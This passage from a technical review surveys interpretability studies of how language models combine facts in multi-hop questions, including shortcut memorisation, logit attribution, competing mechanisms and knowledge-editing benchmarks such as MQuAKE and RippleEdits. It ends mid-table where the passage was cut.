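Balesni and colleagues then replaced the invented second fact with a real one. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional woman, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language, and asked who created her favourite language. The model could have learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 small datasets, it recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out steps. If it could succeed only when it knew the real fact, it answered roughly three in ten of the questions for which it knew that fact.

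No document could have linked Nadia to Odersky, so this is strong evidence that the model combined two facts. A few cases may be easier than they look. For instance, a model could guess from Nadia's surname that she was born in Finland, which is another of the invented facts, but her surname doesn't suggest a programming language.

Balesni and colleagues found the contrast surprising and did not explain it, but the experiments with small models suggest a reason. In the successful case, the new fact came first, and the second was a real fact that pretraining had probably used in many combinations. In the failed case, the second fact had only appeared alone. These cases resemble the second and fourth rows of Zhang and colleagues' results, which were over 80% and near zero, respectively.

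According to the paper's summary, a model can combine two facts as long as one is natural, but in the experiment the second fact was always natural. If the explanation is right, a model should fail to combine a natural first fact with an invented second one. We could test this by teaching a model an invented fact about who John Lennon's wife was, then asking it who the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" was.

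The design also put little pressure on the models to learn a multi-step route from the 450 worked examples. Each pair supplied two single facts and one two-hop fact. By Wang and colleagues' count, memorising 450 answers takes as much storage as the second copies of 450 birthplaces that a two-step circuit would need. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio of two-hop to single facts may have been too low, and add that nobody knows whether ordinary pretraining text has a higher one.

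They propose that the models failed because a bridge entity has to be both the answer to one fact and the subject of the next. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to represent Hay in a form suited to producing the word "Hay". To find her birthplace, it may need a different form, like the one it builds when it reads her name. Zhang and colleagues' measurements fit this idea. In their ordinary model, the layer 5 state for a bridge entity had a cosine similarity of about zero with the layer 1 state built when the model reads that entity's name. In the looped model, which could combine isolated facts, the similarity was 0.81.

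When both invented facts appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B did answer some two-hop questions without written steps. Balesni and colleagues count this as a success in combining facts, but they also suggest that the model may have learned to predict Showing directly from Russ because both appeared in one document, which would be a shortcut. If so, a model can learn a shortcut from a document even when no sentence in it states the combined fact. That supports the decision to exclude a test question whenever its head entity and answer appear in the same document.

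In the 2025 version of the paper, Balesni and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from either kind of result. A model may succeed on real facts because it memorised the answers, and it may fail on invented facts because of the artificial way it learned them.

### What longer chains require

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how the amount of training needed grows with the number of hops. They trained 12-layer GPT-2 models on profiles of invented people and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The larger of their two worlds has 500 people and 20 relations. These were the smallest training sets they tried that produced at least 80% accuracy on new questions:

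| Hops | Training questions | Share of all possible questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100% |

A model trained on a million four-hop questions reached only 6.3% accuracy. Yao and colleagues describe the growth in the number of training questions required as exponential, though they tested only three chain lengths. The share of possible questions needed for training falls as chains get longer, because the number of possible questions grows twentyfold with each hop.

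They attribute the amount of training data needed mainly to the number of possible relation sequences, not to the number of facts in a chain. When they allowed only one choice for each of the first two relations, 20,000 four-hop questions were enough. But this restriction may also have shortened the chain, because if the first two relations never change, the model can learn to go straight from the head entity to the second bridge entity.

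The order of training made a large difference. A model that practised two-hop, then three-hop, then four-hop questions needed only 100,000 four-hop questions. A model that had the same easier questions mixed in from the beginning still needed 2 million. Yao and colleagues found that the staged training built the early lookups first and added later ones on top.

Longer chains also need more layers. In the smaller world, models of different depths scored as follows:

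| | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Activation patching on a full-sized model fits this pattern, since each bridge entity mattered most in a later layer than the one before it. Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers $L$ needed for $k$ hops:

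$$L \geq \frac{k}{8pdH}.$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits of numerical precision, $d$ the width of the vectors and $H$ the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that attention patterns don't depend on the head entity, and it covers only the worst case, since some sets of relations allow shortcuts with few layers. The bound is also very loose. For the paper's model at 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so one layer would satisfy the bound for any chain of up to that many hops. The practical evidence that more depth is needed comes from the experiments.

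High accuracy on long chains can be misleading even when the experimenter controls all the data. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) describes models trained on chains of up to 40 hops that then seemed to handle 80. Patching on a 60-hop question showed that the prediction depended mostly on the last few relations, so the models had learned to guess the answer from the end of the question.

This was presumably possible because several people can have the same instructor. Each hop can then reduce the number of possible answers, and after enough hops, almost every starting point leads to the same one. The researchers rebuilt their dataset from permutations, in which no two entities share a target, so that hops no longer reduce the number of possible answers.

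### Fixed and shuffled steps

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, used arithmetic problems that contain all the information needed, so the model has no facts to recall. A typical problem is "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b", followed by a request for c. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on problems of up to five steps, with all arithmetic modulo 23 to keep the numbers small. They excluded test problems whose opening steps matched those of a training problem, so the model couldn't reuse a memorised intermediate value.

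When the steps always came in order, the model scored 100% on problems of up to five steps, 99% on six and nearly 90% on seven. Patching showed the influence of the first number passing from one step to the next in successive layers. When Lin and colleagues changed the early numbers but kept the result of the second step the same, the effect faded from that point onwards. So the model had learned a multi-step route, in which the later steps used the intermediate result and not the original numbers.

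They then trained a model on the same problems with the steps shuffled. On five-step problems, accuracy fell to about 40%, and it depended heavily on how often a problem subtracted a variable from something else:

| Variables subtracted | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on five-step problems, steps in order | 92% | 20% | 4% |

Their explanation is that the model skips the intermediate values and strings the numbers together. In the example above, it can get the right answer, 9, from 6+2−3+4 without working out a or b. If the second step is "b=3−a" instead, the 6 and the 2 both have to be subtracted, even though neither has a minus sign in front of it. The model then has to work out a first, or at least keep track of the signs. For the model trained on ordered steps, accuracy on seven-step problems varied only slightly with the number of subtracted variables. More training data didn't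 fix the problem in the model trained on shuffled steps.

Lin and colleagues also call the ordered model's method a shortcut, because it relies on each variable coming from the step just before. But the model still computes every intermediate value, so the method isn't a shortcut in the sense that matters for contradictory answers. Because the layout is regular, the model doesn't have to work out separately which step defines which variable.

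Lin and colleagues found a similar weakness in four large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When GPT-4o answered three-step problems without writing out the steps, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. This fits the idea that it strings numbers together, but they didn't examine its internal activity, and a large model might do worse on such subtractions for another reason.

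Models can also either guess or compute the answers to two-hop questions about facts in the prompt. When the relevant facts are surrounded by irrelevant ones, pretrained models often pick at random among the plausible conclusions, but a little fine-tuning makes them almost perfect. A three-layer transformer trained on this task from scratch also guesses at first, then switches abruptly to a search in which early layers find the bridge entity and later layers use it to find the answer.

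### From small models to large ones

Several of these results hold beyond the smallest models. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern at different model sizes, and Yao and colleagues found that models with up to 770 million parameters needed about as much data as the small ones. The failure to combine two invented facts also occurs in GPT-4o.

These amounts of training, however, don't carry over to commercial models. Wang and colleagues' model fitted its data after about 23 passes and needed more than 1,000 to grok, whereas developers usually train on most pretraining text only a few times. Pretraining text also doesn't cleanly separate combined facts from isolated ones. It presents the same fact in many forms, and a large model may store it in several layers. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which conditions favour each route than of how often a commercial model takes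 it.

The results from small models lend some support to Yang and colleagues' suggestion that two-hop questions through a country are easier than those through a year because training text combines facts about countries more often. The small models learned a multi-step route when each fact appeared in many different combinations, but that route failed when the second fact had never appeared in a combination. Text about thousands of people, cities and companies can naturally lead to facts about a country, while few texts go from a person's year of birth to the host of that year's Olympics.

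The Dallas question meets the conditions for both routes. Many documents mention Dallas and Austin together, which favours the shortcut, and the capital of Texas is useful in text about many other Texan cities, which favours the multi-step route. The experiments on small models don't show whether a memorised answer keeps contributing once the multi-step route has formed. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the bridge entity's state with random noise, accuracy on training questions dropped, so any remaining memorised answers weren't enough to preserve full accuracy. But the noise may also have damaged the memorised route, which needs information about the head entity from the same part of the network.

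## Dividing an answer's score among competing mechanisms

A researcher would have to divide an answer's score between memorisation and the multi-step route to find out whether a memorised answer still contributes once a model has learned both. Researchers have mostly done this for simpler tasks, in which a model recalls one fact, finds an item in the prompt or adds two numbers. These tasks usually have no intermediate fact to skip, so although the results are good evidence of how parallel mechanisms combine, few of them concern shortcuts in the strict sense.

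### Splitting a logit

Because the residual stream is a running total, a researcher can split the logit of "Austin" into one term for the original token vector and one for each attention head and MLP. Write $c_j$ for the output of component $j$, $u$ for the unembedding vector of "Austin" and $s$ for the factor by which normalisation divides the sum. Leaving constants aside,

$$\text{logit(Austin)} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_j c_j \cdot u.$$

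Each term is one component's direct contribution to the score. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) also divide an attention head's contribution among the positions it attends to, such as the words "Dallas" and "capital". They can do this because the head's output is itself a weighted sum over those positions.

The arithmetic is exact for a single run, but interpreting it requires some assumptions. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a contribution to "Austin" matters only relative to what the component adds to other words. Chughtai and colleagues therefore subtract the average over the vocabulary. Removing one component would also change $s$, which would change all the other contributions. Percentages are hard to interpret when some contributions are negative. If three components contribute 6, 4 and −2, the first supplies 75%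 of the total but 60% of the positive part.

For two-hop questions, the most serious problem is that the split credits only the last step. Suppose an early head brings "Texas" to the final position and a late MLP turns it into "Austin". The MLP gets all the credit, and it would get the same credit if it had responded to "Dallas" directly. A split by component can't distinguish the two routes if both end in the same MLP.

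### Recalling a single fact

Chughtai and colleagues studied 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia 2.8B, an open model. They found that some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Other heads attend to the relation and raise the scores of many country names. "Italy" belongs to both groups, so it receives both contributions and gets the highest score. Mixed heads draw on both parts of the prompt, and the MLPs at the final position mostly raise the scores of countries in general.

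The subject heads are not very selective. When the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from, one of them still raises the score of "basketball". The relation heads raise the scores of much the same words whatever the subject.

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 12 but −0.5 for 4 and for 9, so adding the contributions gives the right answer even though neither circuit could do so alone.

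Across the Pythia prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These figures leave out several components that lowered the score. To check that each group mattered, the researchers removed its direct contribution and measured the loss, a penalty that grows as the right answer becomes less probable. They removed only the direct contribution because later components tend to compensate when a head is missing altogether. Converting their losses into typical probabilities of the right answer (geometric means, assuming the usual logarithmic loss) gives these results for two of the relations:

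| Removed | Which sport someone plays | Which country something is in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 60% |
| Subject heads | 45% | 17% |
| Relation heads | 9% | 2% |
| Mixed heads | 5% | 9% |
| MLPs | 2% | 21% |

The subject heads hardly matter for sports questions, presumably because the mixed heads also carry information about the athlete. An average share of 18% is therefore a poor guide to how a particular answer would change without the subject heads.

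Splitting the score by position can also mislead. In the larger Pythia 6.9B, one head attends only to the words of the relation, but it raises the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that an earlier head had copied information about the athlete to the word "sport". When they blocked attention from the relation to the athlete's name, the later head raised the scores of the same sports for every athlete. The split had therefore attributed to the word "sport" an effect that depended on information from the name.

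Like Haiku's general pathway for sports, the relation heads favor answers based on the question's wording and don't skip any intermediate fact. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that adding contributions might also let a model complete "The largest church in the world is located in the city of" without taking two steps in order. They didn't test this, but it would be a real shortcut. In the Dallas example, "Dallas" could directly raise the scores of "Houston" and "Austin", and "capital" could raise those of "Sacramento" and "Austin". "Austin" would then score highest without any contribution from Texas. That would explain how a loose association with the city can produce its state's capital instead of another Texan city. It can't explain why Haiku switched to "Sacramento" when researchers replaced its Texas features with California features.

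### Memory against the prompt

The contributions discussed so far favour the same answer, but *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies mechanisms that favour different ones. It uses prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model can complete by recalling "Apple" or copying "Google". GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers, favoured the copied word in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

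Several heads in the later layers copy "Google" to the final position. Two others, one in layer 10 and one in layer 11, account for about 70% of the attention heads' total contribution favoring "Apple" over "Google". These two also attend to "Google", but they lower its score rather than retrieve "Apple", so the model gives the remembered answer mainly because the copied one is suppressed.

Ortu and colleagues strengthened the suppression by multiplying these two heads' attention to the copied word by five. The share of remembered answers rose from 4% to 50%. Disabling both heads reduced it from about 4% to under 1%. In Pythia 6.9B, strengthening three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%. The researchers chose the best of four multipliers, so the gains may be slightly overstated. Still, such a large effect from changing two or three attention values shows that a few heads can determine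 which of two well-supported answers the model gives.

Which heads have this effect depends a good deal on the prompts. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results, then found that over half of the GPT-2 prompts concerned vehicles or computers. Most of those products have names that contain the answer, like "Honda Aviator". In GPT-2, strengthening the two heads made remembered answers more common than copied ones in only three subject areas, all related to vehicles, computers or telecommunications. In Llama 3.1 8B, altering heads raised the share of remembered answers from 15% to at most 22%.

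Rewording the prompt changed GPT-2's answers as much as altering the heads did. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 gave the remembered answer about half the time, up from 5% with the original format. Replacing "Redefine" with "Fact Check" reduced the share to 3%, so GPT-2 was probably repeating a sentence more than following an instruction.

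Combining the question format with the strengthened heads left only 175 copied answers out of 4,329, but about 1,400 answers were neither the remembered word nor the copied one. When the score of "Google" is lowered, the model gives the next-highest-scoring word, which isn't always "Apple". Recalling "Apple" and copying "Google" each take a single lookup, so no shortcut is involved. But the result does show that a third mechanism can determine which of two competing answers the model gives without raising the score of either.

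### Three ways to find an item in a prompt

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, come closest to measuring a mixture of mechanisms. They studied how models answer questions about lists, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" A model could use the position of Tim's pair, fourth in the list, to retrieve "tea" (the positional mechanism). It could look for the pair that contains "Tim" (the lexical mechanism). Or it could follow a pointer to the word "tea" itself (the reflexive mechanism).

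A model needs the pointer when a question asks for the earlier of two linked words. If someone asks who loves tea, the answer is "Tim", which comes before "tea". The model's state at "Tim" can't contain anything about a later word, so searching for the state that combines Tim with tea would fail.

On an ordinary question, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the model's state from a second prompt and inserted it into the first, at the last position and just before the model retrieves the answer. The second prompt reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" Each mechanism now predicts a different answer to the first prompt:

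| What the inserted state specifies | Answer |
|---|---|
| The second pair in the list | jam |
| The pair containing Ann | ale |
| The word "pie" | pie |

In a repeat of this experiment with lists of 20 groups, the model relied almost entirely on position when the inserted state pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the right one, as if the model had only an approximate position for it. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise and contributed more in the middle. The lexical mechanism dominated when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism dominated when it was the first.

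Gur-Arieh and colleagues then fitted a formula for the score $Y_i$ of the candidate in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. Its width $\sigma$ is greatest when $i_P$ is in the middle of the list. The other two terms each raise the score of one group, by a weight that depends on that group's position in the list. When the answer was the middle item of its group, both weights were low at the start of the list, level through the middle and higher at the end.

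They fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B using 70% of the 8,000 possible combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, and kept the rest for validation and testing. They measured how similar its predicted probabilities were to the model's, on a scale where 1 means identical:

| Version of the formula | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
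| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The last row represents the earlier view that models retrieve such items purely by position. It does worse on average than treating all the groups as equally likely, which scores 0.50.

The researchers computed the similarity of 0.95 from the model's probabilities averaged over 150 interventions for each combination, so it doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. The formula is a plain sum that treats the three contributions as independent, and it fits well even though they interact. For example, when the lexical and positional mechanisms point to nearby groups, the lexical contribution grows and the positional one shrinks.

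The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, though the balance among the mechanisms changed with the length of the text. In one of the smaller models, adding filler sentences between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism and made the positional one less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no information about position for the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

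All three mechanisms identify the item the question asks for, so none of them is a shortcut. The method could still be useful for two-hop questions. A researcher would need many cases where the direct association and the intermediate fact support different answers, and could then fit a weight to each.

### Copying steps or inferring a pattern

*Belief or Circuitry?* examines a contrast closer to the one between a shortcut and a longer computation. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B long sequences produced by random walks over 16 words, arranged in a ring for some sequences and a four-by-four grid for others. Each word in a sequence is a neighbour of the one before. The model could predict the next word by copying what followed the current word earlier, as an induction head does, or by inferring the layout and working out the neighbours from it. A LessWrong post by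 Arditi argues that copying alone explains the results of earlier experiments of this kind.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model does both. They took the final state from a grid sequence and inserted it into a ring sequence that ended on the same word. At layer 30, this moved 99% of the model's preference from the ring's neighbours to the grid's. The model also favoured grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the current word in the ring sequence, which they take as evidence against pure copying.

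That inference is weak because the inserted state came from a grid sequence of 1,400 tokens. A grid of this size has only 24 connections, so the sequence had almost certainly shown all the relevant neighbours. The model could have copied them by layer 30, in which case the patch would have carried over the result.

A second experiment avoids some of this problem. The researchers averaged the difference between grid and ring states over 1,000 sequences of each kind and added that one direction to new ring sequences. At the highest strength they tried, the direction produced 45% of the shift towards the grid, while random directions did almost nothing. So the model probably represents which kind of layout a sequence comes from. But the direction had much less effect on neighbours that the sequence hadn't shown, as we would expect if the model still relied heavily on copying.

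The evidence from the model's internal geometry is mixed. When Kowalyshyn and colleagues interleaved ring and grid sequences, both layouts were visible in separate directions of the same states. Yet their measure of how close neighbouring words are worsened slightly in longer sequences, from 0.79 to 0.83 (lower is better). Even if both mechanisms exist, copying an observed step would be a shortcut in the strict sense only on questions that depend on the layout, because a model can name a neighbour it has already seen without knowing the layout.

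### Adding 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it also uses two mechanisms at once, but each supplies a different part of the answer. In the attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues made for this sum, one pathway estimates the total and the other computes its last digit. The first combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and activates a feature for sums near 92. In the second, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5, and the two pathways together give 95.

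Some invented scores show how this works:

| Candidate | Near 92 | Ends in 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 92 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 95 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 105 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the estimate only has to be right to within about five. The model doesn't need to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, as people do on paper, because the estimate of the size already allows for it. (When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described carrying the 1.)

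The model needs both pathways to reach 95, so neither is a shortcut that could replace the other. With only the estimate, 92 would have the highest score in the table, and the last digit alone wouldn't distinguish 95 from 85 or 105. By contrast, the association between Dallas and Austin could be enough to produce "Austin" without a second pathway.

Haiku seems to have memorised that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, but it uses this fact as one step in a calculation. A shortcut would be a stored link from the whole problem, 36 + 59, directly to 95.

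*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a similar arrangement among individual neurons, which it calls a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron responds to a simple numerical pattern and raises the scores of answers that fit it. For example, one neuron in layer 30 most strongly raises "5", "005" and "05", and the paper classifies it by that pattern and also by a range of results from 4 to 6. Its ten most favoured numbers also include 948 and 891, which fit neither description. A single neuron would therefore be unreliable, and the right answer has to come from many neurons whose errors don't coincide.

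This arrangement is looser than the one in Haiku's graph, with many overlapping rules instead of two neat pathways. Part of the difference may come from the methods, since researchers group Haiku's features by hand, and a group can hide many differences among its features. In both descriptions, the answer comes from the sum of several rules' contributions rather than from any single rule.

### Disabling heads that favour the wrong step

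Competing mechanisms also affect reasoning that a model writes out. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models on seven tasks, including multiplication and counting objects, that can be made longer while remaining the same kind of task. The models made more mistakes as the number of steps grew, and most of the increase came from one or two kinds of mistake in each task.

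Li and colleagues compared the model's internal activity when it made these mistakes with its activity when it got the same kind of step right. In Qwen2.5 7B, six of the ten heads that contributed most to the next word were the same whether that word was right or wrong. Largely the same heads therefore write both right and wrong answers, and what they write depends on information from earlier heads, some of which strengthen the wrong answer and suppress the right one. A logit split would miss much of this because it counts only the direct contributions of the heads that write the word, not the influence of earlier heads on them.

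Disabling just one of the harmful heads often restored the right word. Li and colleagues built a correction method on this finding. When the model's prediction of the next word is uncertain, a small trained network chooses a head to disable from a list of those that often cause errors. The method raised Qwen's average accuracy across the seven tasks by 6.8 percentage points. When the researchers supplied the exact location of each error, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 61.3%, so much of the potential gain depends on knowing when to intervene.

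These results are good evidence that the right answer is often present in the network when the model writes a wrong one. They are much weaker evidence about shortcuts, because a head can favour a wrong answer for other reasons. In one task, the model must track a state through a series of actions by named people. With 50 actions, 78.6% of Qwen's errors came from recalling the wrong name. That looks more like failing to find the right item in a long list than skipping a step.

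## Changing one fact and checking the answers that depend on it

Changing the state a model gives for Dallas should also change the capital it gives if the model first identifies Texas and then Austin, but not if it gets Austin directly from Dallas. Researchers can test this with knowledge editing, which alters a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one factual question without changing unrelated answers. Developers want such methods because facts go out of date and retraining is expensive.

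One common method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes a single matrix. The second matrix of an MLP, $W$, turns the activity of the MLP's units, $k$, into an output $Wk$. To move Dallas to Ohio, ROME records the activity $k^*$ at the last token of "Dallas" and finds an output $v^*$ that makes the model answer "Ohio". He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, give the new matrix as

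$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*},$$

where $C$ summarises the activity that ordinary text produces. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k^*$ gives exactly $v^*$. For any other input $k$, the change is proportional to $(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k$, which should be small unless $k$ resembles $k^*$. The edit therefore acts only when something like "Dallas" passes through this particular layer.

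The same experiments also include MEMIT, which extends ROME to several layers, and MEND, which trains a second network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning update into a more local one.

### What each route predicts

Suppose the edit to Dallas works, and the model knows that the capital of Ohio is Columbus.

| Question | Multi-step route uses the edit | Shortcut decides the answer | Multi-step route uses an unedited copy |
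|---|---|---|---|
| Which state is Dallas in? | Ohio | Ohio | Ohio |
| What is the capital of the state containing Dallas? | Columbus | Austin | Austin |
| The same question, with written steps | Columbus | Columbus | Columbus |

With written steps, the model first writes "Ohio" and then only has to recall Ohio's capital. Without them, we would expect a model that uses a shortcut to answer "Austin". But we would expect the same answer if the model still has "Dallas is in Texas" stored somewhere the edit didn't reach, or if it applies the edit only to certain wordings. The last two columns are identical, so we can't use these three questions to distinguish a shortcut from an unedited copy of the fact.

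The table also assumes that one route decides the answer. If both routes contribute, a model that answers "Columbus" may still have a shortcut that favours "Austin".

### How badly early editing methods did

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, built a large set of such questions from Wikidata, with 9,218 cases based on invented changes and 1,868 based on real ones, such as a new head of government. Each case chains two to four facts, all of which GPT-J could recall, and comes with three wordings of the question. A case counts as correct if the model gets any of the three right. These are the results for GPT-J on 3,000 of the invented changes, with the edits for one case made at a time:

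| | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop questions, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Shortcuts are unlikely to explain all of this. A model that writes out the steps should largely avoid them, yet accuracy recovered to only about half its original level at best. The scores also don't distinguish a model that still gives the old answer from one that produces nonsense.

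When Zhong and colleagues applied the edits for all 3,000 cases at once, MEMIT's accuracy with written steps fell to 5.4%. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that in 998 of these cases, an edit from another case made the listed answer wrong. This problem affects only tests that combine many edits, and Zhong and colleagues corrected the dataset in September 2024.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of 4,000 edits that tests six kinds of consequence. Two of these are two-hop questions. If the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the first type asks for the profession of Prince's sibling, and the second asks for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and only questions for which the model had the necessary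 knowledge beforehand. GPT-2 answered about 38% of each type correctly after edits with ROME. After edits with MEND, it answered 17% of the first type and 14% of the second correctly.

They then sorted 200 failures from each of three models edited with ROME. The model had kept the old answer in 27% of the failures for GPT-2, 24% for GPT-NeoX and 20.5% for LLaMA. In the rest, it declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer. The samples cover all six kinds of test, so these rates aren't specific to two-hop questions. They suggest, though, that most failures involve damage or confusion rather than the old answer persisting.

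Popular subjects were harder on the tests of logical consequences, where ROME on GPT-J passed 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because an edit to a popular subject affects more facts. We would also expect a gap like this if the model had directly memorised more of the facts related to popular subjects.

### Looking for the shortcut behind an old answer

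In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many of the answers that stay the same after an edit come from shortcuts. For each of the 3,000 MQuAKE cases, they counted how often the head entity and the original answer appear together in Wikipedia. More than two thirds of the pairs appeared together at least once. For a question about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, the pair was Twitter and the United States, which appeared together 35,435 times.

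They also looked for signs of shortcuts inside GPT-J, using a method called Knowledge Neurons. It scores each MLP unit by its effect on the probability $P$ of the right answer:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \frac{\bar{w}}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar{w}\right)}{\partial w}.$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the unit's normal activity. The method raises the unit from zero to that level in $m=20$ steps and adds up the effect. If the probability is 0.1 with the unit off and 0.4 with it on, the score is about 0.3.

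Ju and colleagues reasoned that a model that takes the steps in turn should use many of the same units for the multi-hop question as for the single questions, so a low overlap would indicate a shortcut. The overlap was 2.89% for pairs that appear together more than ten times and 3.41% for the rest. When the model wrote out its steps, the figures were 3.46% and 3.61%. The differences are in the predicted direction but tiny. The overlap was under 4% even when the model stated each fact in turn, which suggests that the measure misses most of what the two kinds of question have in common.

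The editing results are more informative. Ju and colleagues counted a shortcut failure when the model answered every single-fact question as edited but still gave the original answer to the multi-hop question. Across two models and three editing methods, this happened with at least one of the three wordings in 15% to 24% of cases, and with all three in 9% to 12%. The abstract describes this as about 20% of the failures, but the percentages are shares of all cases, including successes. Excluding cases where the single-fact edits didn't work raises the range for at least one wording to 24% to 37%.

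These figures are better read as an upper limit on shortcuts, because the definition also covers cases where the model used an unedited copy of the fact. The cases where the model kept the old answer under all three wordings had higher co-occurrence counts on average, which points towards shortcuts. But unedited copies could also explain this. Pairs with high counts tend to be well known, and a model may store well-known facts such as "Dallas is in Texas" in more places, leaving more copies for an edit to miss. A fairer comparison would use head entities that are equally common but differ in how often they appear with the answer.

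Ju and colleagues also tried removing the shortcuts. For pairs that appear together more than ten times, they found the units most responsible for the multi-hop answer and set them to zero. The table gives the share of cases with each result for at least one wording:

| | Old answer, before erasing | Old answer, after erasing | New answer, before erasing | New answer, after erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
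| GPT-J, ROME | 18.8% | 17.5% | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| Llama 2, ROME | 32.1% | 25.4% | 17.7% | 19.2% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 29.3% | 22.1% | 17.5% | 20.1% |
| Llama 2, MEND | 31.1% | 21.5% | 25.0% | 23.8% |

If only a shortcut had been blocking a working multi-step route, the new answer should have gained roughly what the old one lost. In GPT-J with ROME it gained slightly more, though both changes were small. In Llama 2 it gained much less, and with MEND it became less common. Ju and colleagues had also chosen these units because they supported the answer to the multi-hop question, so some of them could belong to a multi-step route that reads an unedited copy of the fact. Erasing them would make the old answer less common whether they belonged to a shortcut or to such a route.

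### Moving the edit to other layers

The layer an edit changes matters because a two-hop question doesn't name the bridge entity, which links the two facts. Suppose we edit the capital of Texas to be Houston, then ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The bridge entity is Texas, and if the model derives it after the edited layer, it will still retrieve Austin. *CaKE* (2025) attributes many multi-hop failures to this problem. It also describes the reverse problem with methods that edit late layers, where an edit to the first fact comes too late to affect the second step. Small models trained on invented facts fail in a similar way when the second fact is stored only in their early layers.

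He and colleagues tested this in GPT-J by using ROME at different depths, then by writing the same edit into six layers at once. These are the shares of two-hop questions it got right:

| Edited layers | First fact edited | Second fact edited |
|---|---|---|
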